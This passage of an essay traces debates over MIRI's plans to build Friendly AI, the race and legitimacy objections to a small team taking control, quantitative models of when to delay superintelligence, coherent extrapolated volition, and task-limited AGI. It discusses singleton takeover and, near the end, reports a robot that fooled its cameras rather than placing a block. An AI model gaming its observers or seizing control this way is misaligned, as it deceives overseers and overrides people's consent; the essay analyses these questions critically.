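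This concession makes the plan much harder for a small charity. A team that has to hide for two years needs the security of a government weapons programme as well as good mathematicians. Carl Shulman, who later worked for the institute, made a related point about a firm that had learned to copy human workers in software. He thought any American or Chinese president who understood the situation would probably nationalise it.

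Up to 2026, AI developed more as Hanson expected, at least in this respect. The leading systems came from several large companies that learned from one another's work, not from a small team working alone. This is weaker evidence about what would happen once AIs do nearly all their own research, the case Yudkowsky had in mind.

### Whether the plan was an attempt to take over the world

Hanson also objected to the project's aim. He argued that people can treat any important new technology as a total war, in which each side refuses to cooperate because it thinks the other wants complete victory. In his view, such a war exists as soon as any substantial group believes in it, so he thought it dangerous to talk loosely about a technology that would have only one winner. He preferred firms to seek ordinary profits and come to depend on one another.

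Yudkowsky replied that the danger of a self-fulfilling prophecy depends on the technology:

- If progress is smooth enough, nobody can win outright, even if everyone keeps their discoveries secret.
- If it is somewhat steep, one party will pull ahead when people keep secrets but not when they share.
- If it has cliffs, somebody will eventually make a discovery that gives them the option of taking over, however much people have shared before.

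People can create a winner by expecting one only in the middle case. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology probably belonged there, but that AI had cliffs. If he was right about AI, this is a good answer. Someone who was unsure had a harder choice, because sharing research would prevent a race in the middle case but might help a careless project over the cliff in the last case.

The two men also wanted different futures. Yudkowsky found a world without a singleton abhorrent. Like Bostrom, he feared wasteful arms build-ups and races for space, and he saw no way for such a world to stop a sadist from torturing huge numbers of captive minds. If AIs improved too slowly for one to take over, he still wanted uploaded people to set up a common authority under majority control.

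Yudkowsky denied that building Friendly AI meant imposing his own views. The AI would work out what the whole human species would agree on after reflection, and take its goals from that rather than from its programmers' politics. He personally hoped for a superintelligence that would set up better rules, fade into the background and vanish when people no longer needed it. Hanson answered that Yudkowsky would still have chosen this indirect goal, and that many people would not be grateful for it and would see the attempt as "an act of war against them". Yudkowsky compared himself to someone who divides a pie into equal shares instead of taking it all, and said that wanting a democracy had not made George Washington a tyrant.

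Yudkowsky continued his defence a few days later in a post called "Not Taking Over the World". He wrote that if somebody builds a rapidly improving AI and can choose its goals precisely, it takes some work *not* to take over the world. He asked what Hanson would do with unlimited power. Doing nothing would also be a choice, he argued, because it would leave the sick sick and the poor poor. But a person with unlimited power could not excuse tyranny as a way to watch or restrain his enemies. Hanson replied that he thought this possibility unlikely but approved of somebody planning for it, as long as it did not draw too much attention away from likelier futures.

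Yudkowsky's question is a good one for someone who already has power, but it does not address the objection that other people would reasonably resist a group trying to get it. They could not check the AI's goals themselves and would have to take the group's word for them. The comparison with Washington also leaves out that electors chose him as president and that he left office after two terms. Nobody had chosen the institute, and people could not have removed its AI if they disliked the result.

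### The risk of losing to a less careful project

In 2008, Shane Legg told Yudkowsky that it was risky to solve Friendliness before designing an AGI, and that somebody else would probably finish first. In a further comment under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he argued that the institute's work was unlikely to affect the future of humanity, because it was one small group among many, was working on a harder version of the problem, and allowed itself fewer methods. Another reader replied that "we're all doomed" if Legg was right.

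Yudkowsky answered that Friendliness was not a separate part that researchers could leave until later. He described Friendly AI research as AGI research that excluded unstable designs. He also thought researchers could not see what the problem required until they stopped thinking about rivals and time pressure, because being in a hurry would not make the problem any easier.

Shulman was more willing to consider the competition. He accepted that a project might sensibly drop some precautions if a more reckless one would otherwise win, but warned that the argument goes wrong when people apply it in a biased way. Some invented figures show how easily this can happen. Suppose a careful team has a 10% chance of finishing first and an 80% chance of building a safe AI if it does. By hurrying, it can raise its chance of finishing first to 30%, but its chance of building a safe AI falls to 40%. The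 result then depends on how safe its rivals are:

| Chance that a rival's AI is safe | Chance of a safe outcome if the team is careful | Chance of a safe outcome if it hurries |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 19% |
| 20% | 26% | 26% |
| 25% | 30.5% | 29.5% |

Most teams probably underestimate how careful their rivals are, and a team that does so even slightly will hurry when it should not.

The institute might also have helped without building the first AGI. In 2010 a reader suggested that if Yudkowsky finished a theory of Friendliness while somebody else finished an AGI, they might be able to combine the two. This would answer Legg's objection only if people could add Friendliness to an AGI that wasn't designed for it.

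The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought the institute had exaggerated the danger. In *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)* (2010), he complained that he had to construct the institute's argument himself because nobody had written it down clearly. As he reconstructed it, an advanced AGI without a provably Friendly design would probably improve very suddenly and end up with goals that were bad for people. He thought the argument made sense if one accepted its premises, but he did not accept them. Legg's objection was more awkward for the institute because it did not require anyone to doubt the danger. Even if an AGI without a proof of safety would kill everyone, another group could still build AGI before the group that insisted on a proof.

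### Wei Dai's alternative

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, suggested in a 2004 message that the institute might do more good by drawing attention to the dangers of unsafe AI than by trying to build Friendly AI. It could also, he said in the message, which *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* quotes, study human thinking and plan how to make people more intelligent once the technology existed.

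Dai later made the second suggestion more specific. He wanted to invest in cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people as gifted as the mathematician John von Neumann. He also wanted to try to delay all significant work on AI until these children were old enough to research Friendly AI. This would take decades even if the methods worked immediately.

Yudkowsky doubted in his 2008 chapter that people had that much time. Steven Byrnes, replying to Dai in 2025, pointed out that most living geniuses don't work on making AI safe. He thought existing geniuses had done more to advance unsafe AI than Friendly AI. More geniuses would probably speed up both kinds of research and lead to the same outcome sooner.

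Byrnes's reply is a strong objection to producing geniuses without a delay. It is weaker against Dai's full proposal, which included a delay, because the new geniuses could not speed up research that people had agreed to postpone. But if people can postpone AI for thirty years, ordinary researchers can use the time too, so much of the benefit comes from the delay. Dai's 2004 suggestion was therefore probably more important, since a long delay would require many people to understand the danger.

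### Whether a small team could know that it was right

By 2013 Dai had another objection, which applied even if the institute finished first. Shulman had argued that a small team could hold itself to very high standards of proof and abandon any design it could not show to be safe. Dai (2013), in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, doubted that such a team could ever meet those standards, and pointed out that philosophers have fully solved almost none of their important problems. The designers of a Friendly AI would have to make many philosophical assumptions, some of which might then govern the world forever. Dai saw little point in a cautious team trying to build a Friendly AI if it could foresee that it would never be sure enough to switch it on.

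One reader replied that this record is misleading, because people stop calling a problem philosophical once somebody solves it. Dai answered that the solved problems were mostly ones whose proposed answers people could check by experiment or mathematical proof. The problems in designing a Friendly AI did not seem to be of this kind.

Yudkowsky expected the true answers to the philosophical problems to be short, perhaps a page each, once people had cleared up their confusions. He was not much troubled that other philosophers had failed, because he thought they worked in a completely different way from him. Dai pointed out that a short answer can still be hard to find. For example, the answer to the mathematical question of whether P equals NP is yes or no, but nobody knows which. Dai worried less that Yudkowsky would fail to solve the problems than that he would get them wrong and believe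 he had solved them.

Dai had the stronger argument. Someone with a new method may well succeed where others have failed, but he would also feel confident if the method were bad. Yudkowsky's own history supports Dai, since in 2000 he was confident enough in a mistaken theory of morality to try to build a superintelligence based on it.

Paul Christiano, who had done mathematical research with the institute, gave a better reply. He doubted that the designers needed to settle these questions. They could try to build machines that left people in control, or that pursued what people would want if they had thought for longer, which would give people time to work on the philosophy later. Dai thought careful developers would fall behind if they tried this, because each new kind of AI would need new safety work that they could not do in advance, and less careful developers would not wait for it.

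### The cost of doing the research at all

Dai also worried that research on Friendly AI would bring AGI closer, because the two subjects overlap. The institute was publishing mathematical problems and running workshops on them, and Dai thought this might attract some people who cared only about the puzzles and would keep working on them after they became dangerous. Dai asked how the institute would get everyone to stop if it decided that the work had become dangerous.

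Christiano tentatively favoured anything that brought serious safety work forward by twice as much as it brought AI forward. If safety work began two years sooner and AI arrived one year sooner, for instance, safety researchers would gain a year to prepare, but anyone working on another remedy, such as a treaty or the enhancement of human intelligence, would lose a year. This trade-off looks good only to someone who expects most of the protection to come from technical research.

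Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, defended the research on more modest grounds than Yudkowsky did. He thought a non-profit had only a slim chance of building a Friendly AI before the rest of the world built an AGI, but that the work might still show how hard the problem was and which parts others could help with. He also thought an AI that had received more safety work would be better than one that had received less. Dai was not sure of this, because an AI that got human values slightly wrong might create enormous suffering and so could be worse than an indifferent AI that simply killed everyone. Muehlhauser agreed that this was possible and wanted more research on it.

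### A new mission and an old aim in 2013

Early in 2013 Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky rewrote the institute's mission, which was now to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence had a positive impact. The institute would do research, raise awareness and advise others, and would build such an intelligence itself only "as necessary". Muehlhauser called the wording a compromise and hoped the institute would never need to build one. Yudkowsky still usually spoke as though the institute, or a group very much like it, would build one.

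The difference between them showed in October, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, arranged a meeting about the institute's strategy. He brought Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. According to the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Karnofsky began by admitting that the three often told one another the institute had a bad strategy. He wanted to know whether the institute planned to build its own Friendly AI or produce research that anyone could use.

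Yudkowsky said the work had to happen in a project far more worried about safety than any that then existed, though not necessarily "in MIRI's basement". He had never had much hope of giving some other AGI project, thirty years later, results that would make its AI safe. He did not know of any technique that could turn a powerful AI built without regard for safety into a Friendly one. This was also his answer to anyone who hoped to combine a theory of Friendliness with somebody else's AGI.

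Steinhardt was less convinced that safety had to be there from the start. He said that researchers who do more technical work on safety can introduce it later in an AI's development, while including it from the beginning may take less technical work but requires persuading the builders early. Amodei asked whether Yudkowsky would put a Google vision system in a Friendly AI if it could see as well as a person but used statistical methods that nobody fully understood. Yudkowsky said he would be fairly happy to, as long as the learning method was well understood and the system only formed beliefs about the world. He became nervous when a system chose actions, and much more nervous when those actions could change the AI's own code.

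Steinhardt and Yudkowsky also disagreed about testing. Steinhardt thought statistical evidence might give some assurance that a complicated AI would behave well. Yudkowsky trusted such evidence only when new cases resembled those already tested. He argued that a system that worked in 10,000 simulations might fail in the real world, and that a superintelligence would face conditions that no earlier test had included. He doubted that testing could give even 90% confidence.

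This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on tests, and it also undermined the institute's plan to influence the future. Muehlhauser said at the meeting that the easiest route to AGI was probably a huge, messy combination of machine learning and narrower programs. If people were likely to take that route, and the institute's results could not make such an AI safe, then its research would matter only if an unusually careful project came first, which Legg had thought unlikely five years earlier.

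### If alignment had been easy

Legg's objection would have been much weaker if the institute had easily found a sound design for a Friendly AI in 2013, because he expected Friendliness to take longer than AGI. The institute would then have needed only to finish the rest of the AI first, or to persuade whoever was ahead to use its design. Hanson could still have doubted that any one project would get far enough ahead to protect the world from all the others, since that depends on how fast AI improves and how well developers can copy one another.

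Dai's objection about certainty would also have remained. Even if half of all serious designs are safe, a team still has to find out whether its own is one of them. If its checks approve every safe design and catch 90% of the unsafe ones, about one in eleven approved designs will still be unsafe. To reduce that share to one in a hundred, the checks would have to catch about 99% of unsafe designs, but a small group that shares the same philosophical assumptions is badly placed to notice when those assumptions are wrong.

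Whether a one-in-eleven chance of disaster is acceptable depends on what would happen otherwise. If a reckless project is about to launch an AI with an 80% chance of killing everyone, the team should probably go ahead. If the team could wait ten years while outsiders look for mistakes, going ahead would be indefensible. Byrnes defended the old plan this way in 2025. He called it a very bad plan that its supporters had thought better than the alternatives, and he doubted that a large international project would be any better at choosing a philosophy or finding hidden dangers.

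Hanson's complaint about legitimacy applies even if alignment is easy. A perfectly safe design would make the institute's AI good for people, but it would not give a few researchers the right to decide for everyone to switch it on. Dai himself made this point in 2025. Yudkowsky could answer that somebody has to act without permission in an emergency, but in 2013 he was talking about projects that might be thirty years away, which left plenty of time to ask for permission.

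## When waiting pays, from Bostrom's 2014 book to recent models

If AGI was thirty years away in 2013, people also had time to ask whether to delay it further. Since 2002, Bostrom had wanted to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but he had not explained how to weigh the danger of hurrying against the danger of waiting. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) made this easier to think about by separating risks that grow with time from those that do not.

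### State risks and step risks

A state risk comes from a certain condition and adds up for as long as the condition lasts. For example, each year that countries keep large nuclear arsenals brings some chance of nuclear war. A step risk comes from a transition and ends when the transition is over. Bostrom compared it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger.

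Bostrom thought creating a superintelligence would be a step risk, at least if it happened suddenly. The danger would depend on how well its makers had prepared. A ten-year delay would not increase this risk, and would reduce it if researchers used the time well. But the delay would increase every state risk that a friendly superintelligence could have removed.

Suppose that launching a superintelligence today carries a 20% risk of existential disaster, and that a successful launch would end all other existential risks. If those other risks come to 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving fifty years of delay is 0.999^50, or 95.1%, so the delay costs about 4.9%. Launching now gives humanity an 80% chance. Waiting gives it 95.1% × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the risk from AI after fifty years. Waiting is therefore better only if *p* is below about 15.9%. The result changes a good deal with the size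 of the other risks and the length of the delay:

| Other risks, per year | Cost of waiting 10 years | AI risk must fall from 20% to below | Cost of waiting 50 years | AI risk must fall from 20% to below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 19.9% | 0.5% | 19.6% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 19.2% | 4.9% | 15.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 11.5% | 39.5% | No reduction is enough |

If other risks have a 1% chance of ending humanity each year, humanity has a 60.5% chance of surviving fifty years, so even perfectly safe AI would not justify a delay that long. A delay of up to about 22 years could be worthwhile if it made AI safe enough.

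The example slightly understates the case for waiting, because a friendly superintelligence might not remove every other danger. It also understates the case for hurrying, because it assumes that nobody else launches an unsafe AI during the delay.

### How large the other risks are

Natural disasters hardly affect the calculation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite an estimate that the natural risk is below one in 870,000 a year, based on the record of natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammal species. Over fifty years, that comes to less than 0.006%.

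The risks people create are much harder to estimate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 0.1% a year, a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change. Stern assumed this rate, rather than deriving it from evidence, to allow for the possibility that future generations would never exist.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated risks for the next hundred years. He put engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers of human origin at 1 in 30 each, other human dangers at 1 in 50, and nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at about 1 in 1,000 each. If these risks are independent, together they come to about 8.7% in a century, or 0.09% a year. Ord put unaligned AI at 1 in 10.

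Forecasters with good records on other questions were less worried. In a tournament whose results the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 0.074% from nuclear war and 0.01% from engineered germs. Specialists in these subjects estimated 0.55% and 1%, which together come to about 0.02% a year. These figures cover only extinction, while Ord also counted disasters that humanity survives but never recovers from.

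Based on the specialists' figures or Ord's, a fifty-year delay would have to reduce a 20% risk from AI by roughly one to four percentage points to be worthwhile. That is a modest reduction to expect from fifty years of research, if people can sustain the delay that long.

*Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, gives Kenzi Amodei's version of an argument that these estimates are too low. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars but have seen no civilisation spreading among them, so something must stop nearly all civilisations from getting that far. A hostile superintelligence is unlikely to be the obstacle because it would presumably spread visibly too. If the obstacle lies ahead of humanity, it is therefore more likely to be some other danger, perhaps one that comes before AI. But the obstacle may lie in the past, for instance if life hardly ever begins, and then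 the absence of visible civilisations is no reason to worry about the coming century. One reader also pointed out that an AI could destroy its makers and then not spread through space.

### When to stop waiting

In practice, a launch could be delayed by more or less than fifty years. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) worked out when waiting stops being worthwhile. Another year helps as long as the proportional increase in the chance of a safe launch is larger than the chance that something else destroys humanity that year.

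If the risk from AI falls at a steady rate λ, and other dangers carry an annual risk δ, the best time to launch AI is when its risk reaches δ/(λ + δ). With λ at 10% and δ at 0.1%, that is about 1%. If the risk from AI starts at 20%, it takes about 29 years to fall that far. The model also implies that people should launch eventually, however dangerous AI remains, if the other risks never fall below some minimum. This implication, like Moravec's argument from growth, gives no reason to hurry.

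Binder counts only whether humanity survives to realise its potential. A government may care more about its own survival, which is usually less secure than humanity's. If it thinks it has a 1% chance of being destroyed each year, then by the same formula it should launch when the risk from AI is still about 9%. Binder concluded that publishing a safety technique might increase the danger, because a selfish government might then launch an AI that was safe enough for its own purposes but not for humanity's.

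In Binder's own model, though, that government would eventually launch at 9% anyway. The technique does harm only if the government would otherwise have waited longer, perhaps because its quarrel with a rival ended before it launched.

### What changes if only living people count

Bostrom reached a very different answer in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) by counting only the interests of people who are already alive. He compared building superintelligence to having a risky operation for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejected the comparison to playing Russian roulette.

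He assumed that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400 years by keeping everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching gives people more years on average as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone. This is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%, so the 97% figure depends mostly on the hope of ending ageing.

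When people can also choose the date, the model usually recommends some delay if the danger is high and research is reducing it. Some of the results in the paper's tables are:

| Fall in AI risk, per year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | Wait 8.1 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
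| 50% | Wait 6.8 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |

If the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay in Bostrom's model is about eight months. Binder's formula gives 29 years for the same AI. The answers differ because a living person in Bostrom's model has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which is 25 times the risk of extinction in Binder's example. Someone who cares about all future generations should therefore be far more patient than someone who cares only about people alive now. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, if all future lives count equally, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

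Even for people alive now, the recommended delay depends on what they want. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. When Bostrom gave later years less weight, the recommended delays mostly became longer. A 3% yearly discount, for example, lengthened one from eight months to 2.6 years. He also found that old and sick people have more reason to hurry than young and healthy ones. People who expected ordinary medicine to slow ageing soon could wait much longer for superintelligence.

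In a more detailed version of the model, researchers make the most progress on safety just after they have a working AGI, because they can test the real system and use it to help them. Bostrom therefore suggested moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing for a few months or years before releasing it fully. This is sensible if the rapid progress on safety happens and the developer is able to pause. But Bostrom assumed this progress without showing that it would occur, and he admitted that the leading developer was only a few months ahead.

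In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström called the paper accelerationist and the position abhorrent. "Accelerationist" fits Bostrom's advice about reaching AGI better than his advice about releasing it. Bostrom wrote that the paper did not by itself support any particular policy, and he left the interests of future generations for later work. In what appears to be his reply on LessWrong, he said he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct. The paper is best read as a calculation for people who count only existing people, not as evidence that haste makes humanity's long-term survival more likely.

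### Growth, consumption and survival

Trammell and Aschenbrenner asked how the overall speed of technological progress affects humanity's chance of survival. In their simplest model, the yearly risk depends only on which technologies exist. Society passes through each level of technology once, so faster progress means less time at the dangerous levels. If later technology eventually makes the world safe, faster progress improves the odds of survival. Stopping progress is the worst choice in this model because people then face today's risk forever.

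They then added a planner who can give up some consumption for safety. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend more on safety. The yearly risk rises at first, then falls. In one simulation, it starts at 0.1% today and begins to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has about a 65% chance of never destroying itself. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

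This is a good argument against stopping all technology, but it gives little reason to hurry AI. The simplest result holds only if everything that affects the risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety improves at a fixed pace while risky technology accelerates, and the chance of survival drops to zero. A rush to build AI before anyone knows how to control it looks more like this example. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also found that when the danger comes from developing a technology rather than from having it, faster progress may raise the risk, lower it or leave it unchanged.

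A reader of an early version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, asked why its graphs covered hundreds of years when most discussions of AI risk look 20 to 100 years ahead. This is a fair complaint, because AI may arrive long before growing wealth has much effect on safety. In the 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner still concluded that the safest rate of technological growth is usually positive and may be high.

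In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones weighed the danger of AI against its effect on living standards. He assumed that using AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a yearly extinction risk of 1% or 2%. He estimated that Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. At a 1% risk, the expected loss is about 6% of a year's consumption, so the 10% gain is worth it. At 2%, the loss is about 12%, so people should switch the AI off immediately.

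At a 1% risk, the answer depends on how much people value extra wealth once they are already rich:

- If the benefit of extra consumption shrinks slowly, people should use AI for 40 years. They become 55 times richer, but accept a one-in-three chance of extinction.
- If it shrinks somewhat faster, they should stop after 4.5 years. They become 57% richer and accept a 4% chance of extinction.

Jones made up the risk figures to show how the trade-off works, so these results are illustrations rather than forecasts. He also found that people should accept much more risk if AI helps them live longer, because longer life and extinction are both measured in years of life.

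Jones's calculation includes future people, but their number does not affect how much risk it justifies, because each of them gains from growth and loses from extinction. His simple model leaves out the possibility that AI could prevent other existential disasters. It therefore tests whether wealth can justify the danger of AI, but not Yudkowsky's claim that a Friendly AI could save humanity.

Small changes to such models can reverse their conclusions. Tom Houlden extended Jones's model to ask when a pause would help. In an August 2025 update to his summary, he reported an error in his code and said the corrected results favored pausing in some cases.

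### When the AI already in use is dangerous

Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks is harder to apply once powerful AI exists, because AI then becomes a state risk too. The economist Li Gan modelled this in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). The longer people use a dangerous model, the more chances they have to lose control of it. Training a stronger one adds a separate step risk. Slowing down therefore leaves people using today's models for longer, and helps only if safety research offsets the risk added by the extra months.

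In Gan's model, a laboratory divides its computing power, which quadruples each year, among customers, safety research and work on more capable AI. If it starts its usual programme a year late, it can proceed at the same pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, which leaves plenty for safety. The scenario starts with a 75% chance of losing control of AI if the laboratory proceeds at full speed, a figure Gan took from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. One policy, which devotes all the computing power to safety first, cuts this to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

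The model supports a short delay, but only if safety research works well enough. If a given amount of research provides less than 57% of the protection Gan assumed, no policy can meet both the model's limit on monthly risk and its one-year limit on delay. Nobody has measured how much protection such research provides. Gan reports risk and lost services separately, so readers must decide how much lost service a given reduction in risk is worth.

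### Couplings and faster hardware

In all these models, people can choose when superintelligence arrives. In the 2014 book, Bostrom discussed why that is difficult. Some technologies are coupled, meaning that developing one tends to lead to another, so someone who wants the safer technology first may end up with the more dangerous one.

His main example was brain emulation, which Yudkowsky called uploading. An emulation might share human values, but Bostrom, like Yudkowsky, thought researchers could learn enough from studying the brain to build an AI first. Even if emulation succeeds, people may still face a second transition, to AI. *Superintelligence 27* summarises Bostrom's conclusion that emulation probably makes the first transition safer, but that the benefit is unclear once the second is included.

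Some invented figures show why. Suppose going straight to AI carries a 20% risk of disaster, while emulation carries a 10% risk and the emulations then help reduce the risk from AI to 10%. The chance of surviving both steps is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, barely better than the 80% chance of surviving the direct route. If there is also a 30% chance that the attempt at emulation produces a brain-like AI first, with a 40% risk of disaster, the chance of survival falls to about 75%.

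Faster hardware has a similar problem. It has many uses, but Bostrom shared Yudkowsky's fear that it would let more people build AI with less understanding. It can also leave so much spare computing power that a new AI improves very suddenly. Bostrom saw a possible advantage in this, since a sudden improvement makes a singleton more likely, but on balance he thought faster hardware progress was probably bad for humanity's long-term future.

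If developers stop training AI while chips keep improving, AI may advance suddenly when the pause ends, as Bostrom warned in 2026. In Gan's model, the same growth in computing power reduces the losses from a delay, because the rules control how the laboratory uses that power. A pause is therefore safer if it also limits how quickly developers can use the extra chips afterwards.

### Steering technology in practice

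Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs and colleagues proposed a more practical form of Bostrom's principle in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They recommended delaying technologies that increase risk and advancing three kinds that reduce it. Safety technologies make a dangerous technology less harmful. Defensive technologies, such as vaccines, protect people without changing the source of the danger. Substitutes, such as solar power in place of coal, provide similar benefits with less risk.

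Sandbrink and colleagues thought governments and charities could apply the principle when deciding which research to fund, and that regulators could use it too. The principle works only if people can foresee roughly what a technology will do and can change when it arrives. They argued that both are sometimes possible, and that acting can be worthwhile even after a harmful technology has begun to spread.

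In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc. He wanted to speed up work on technologies that help people protect themselves without giving a central authority more power, such as air filtering, secure software and better ways to check information. Like Peterson and colleagues, he hoped such defences would make a single ruler unnecessary. The same defences would also help against human attackers if AI turned out to be less dangerous than he feared.

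But these defences may not be ready in time. In 2025 Buterin suggested that, if stronger measures became necessary, countries should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. That could give defenders time to catch up, but it would require the kind of worldwide control that d/acc was meant to avoid.

Critics object that nobody can predict the order of inventions, let alone control it. Even experts can badly misjudge a device they built. In 1954, as Nielsen (2026) recounts in *Which Future?*, American scientists expected the hydrogen bomb Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. Research meant to improve safety can also make a risky technology more useful. Training AI on people's judgements of its answers began partly as safety research, and later helped companies turn language models into popular chatbots.

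This is a serious objection to detailed plans for decades of technological development, but a weaker one to modest attempts to make particular technologies arrive a few years sooner or later. Governments made solar power cheaper and more widely used by subsidising it, without needing to predict every later invention. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points out that John von Neumann rejected bans on technology but seems to have thought a few years of such steering was feasible. If transformative AI is close, a few years could be quite valuable.

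Steering the development of AI itself is harder than steering solar power was, because companies compete to release better models and the same research often makes a model both safer and more capable. Funding for vaccines or secure software can help even if forecasts about AI are wrong. Deciding how long to hold back AI requires much better forecasts, because it depends on how fast safety research will reduce the risk and whether every serious developer will wait.

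## From a governing AI to the pivotal act, 2004 to 2022

Most of the calculations about timing assume that a successful superintelligence would end humanity's other dangers, but they don't specify what its makers would tell it to do. In 2004 Yudkowsky wanted the first superintelligence to act across the whole world on the considered wishes of all humanity. By 2016 he wanted it to do a single task that would stop others from building an unsafe AI, and to leave the rest to people.

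### What humanity would want

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, explained his first answer with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done what Fred said but has not helped him. Yudkowsky used "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts. Under his proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an AI would work out what everyone alive would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up together for longer and were closer to the people they wished to be. The AI would act where these wishes agree, or "cohere".

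The AI might give more weight to a strong, clear wish of 10% of people than to a weak, confused wish of 60%, rather than simply counting votes. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, though he was unsure whether to build such rules in from the start.

An AI like this would deal with every other risk at once, without its makers having to list them. Nearly everyone would agree that they don't want to die in a nuclear war or a plague, so the AI would prevent both, along with self-copying weapons and hostile AIs. Yudkowsky guessed that people would not want it to do much more. He described its work as "emergency first aid" and hoped it would give humanity time to grow up. Bostrom later called an AI that acts on its own judgement in this way a "sovereign". If nobody could resist it, it would also be a singleton.

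Yudkowsky did not want the programmers' opinions to count for more than anyone else's. He asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid ruining the future. He would tell them to consult all of humanity rather than their own doctrine, so he thought he should do the same. This question is a good test of whether a goal is fair, but it does not answer Hanson's complaint that nobody had asked the rest of the world for permission.

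Under the plan, the AI could overrule the programmers' bad moral opinions and even replace CEV with something people would like better, but only if the first version already extrapolated people's wishes reasonably well. Yudkowsky considered adding a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers could also switch the AI off and try again, perhaps three times in all. Eventually, though, they would have to set it "irrevocably in motion", and any serious mistake that remained would be permanent and affect everyone.

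Such mistakes are easy to miss. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* discusses a possible way, from Bostrom, to combine conflicting wishes. Delegates bargain as if in a parliament, knowing that if they fail to agree, one of them will be chosen at random as dictator. Suppose 1% of the delegates want everyone else to live in hell, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If the talks fail, the others can expect at best 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. Even a future worth nothing to them would be better, so the 1% could demand almost everything. Thomas Cederborg pointed out this flaw. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed and wrote that anyone who could not reliably spot it, possibly including himself, was not fit to carry out CEV.

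### An AI that does one job

Yudkowsky probably changed his plan in 2015 or early 2016. In March 2016 he wrote on Arbital, a website where he explained his ideas about AI, that MIRI and related organisations had "recently" become more interested in AIs that carry out limited tasks (Yudkowsky 2016, *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*). A commenter under *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* remembered a deliberate switch around 2016 but was not confident of the date.

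The reasons given on Arbital mostly concern the difficulty of CEV. Even its terms, such as "know more", seem to involve value judgements. Programmers might first have to build an AI that could learn what they meant by an instruction, and then tell it to carry out CEV. Yudkowsky thought they were unlikely to get all this right the first time they built something smarter than a person. If AGI was twenty years away or less, he advised starting with a simpler AI and keeping CEV for a later one. These reasons are sensible, but they don't explain what changed his mind, since CEV had been just as complicated in 2004. A commenter under *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* complained that MIRI had never explained the switch.

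The simpler AI was a task AGI, which carries out limited orders from people. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* explains why it might be easier to make safe than a sovereign. It can ask its users questions before and during a job. It needs only enough power for that job, and it can stop when the job is done. Its makers have to describe only the job, not everything people value. Yudkowsky hoped this might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

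He illustrated the remaining problems with the example of ordering an AI to paint all the cars on Earth pink. The AI might paint everything pink in case some of it was a car. It might use white paint, which is cheaper, and shine a pink light on it. It might build tiny machines to do the painting, which would keep copying themselves afterwards, so an off switch would have to stop them as well as the AI. Telling the AI to change as little else as possible would not be enough, because it might freeze everything in place, or alter people's brains so that nobody noticed the pink cars.

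Simple machines already made mistakes of this kind. In a comment on the page, Paul Christiano passed on a story from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. A robot meant to put a block in a slot had instead held the block where it only looked to the cameras as if it was in the slot. The researchers apparently fixed this by giving the robot information about the position of its joints. They could do so because they saw the mistake and the robot could not stop them from correcting it.

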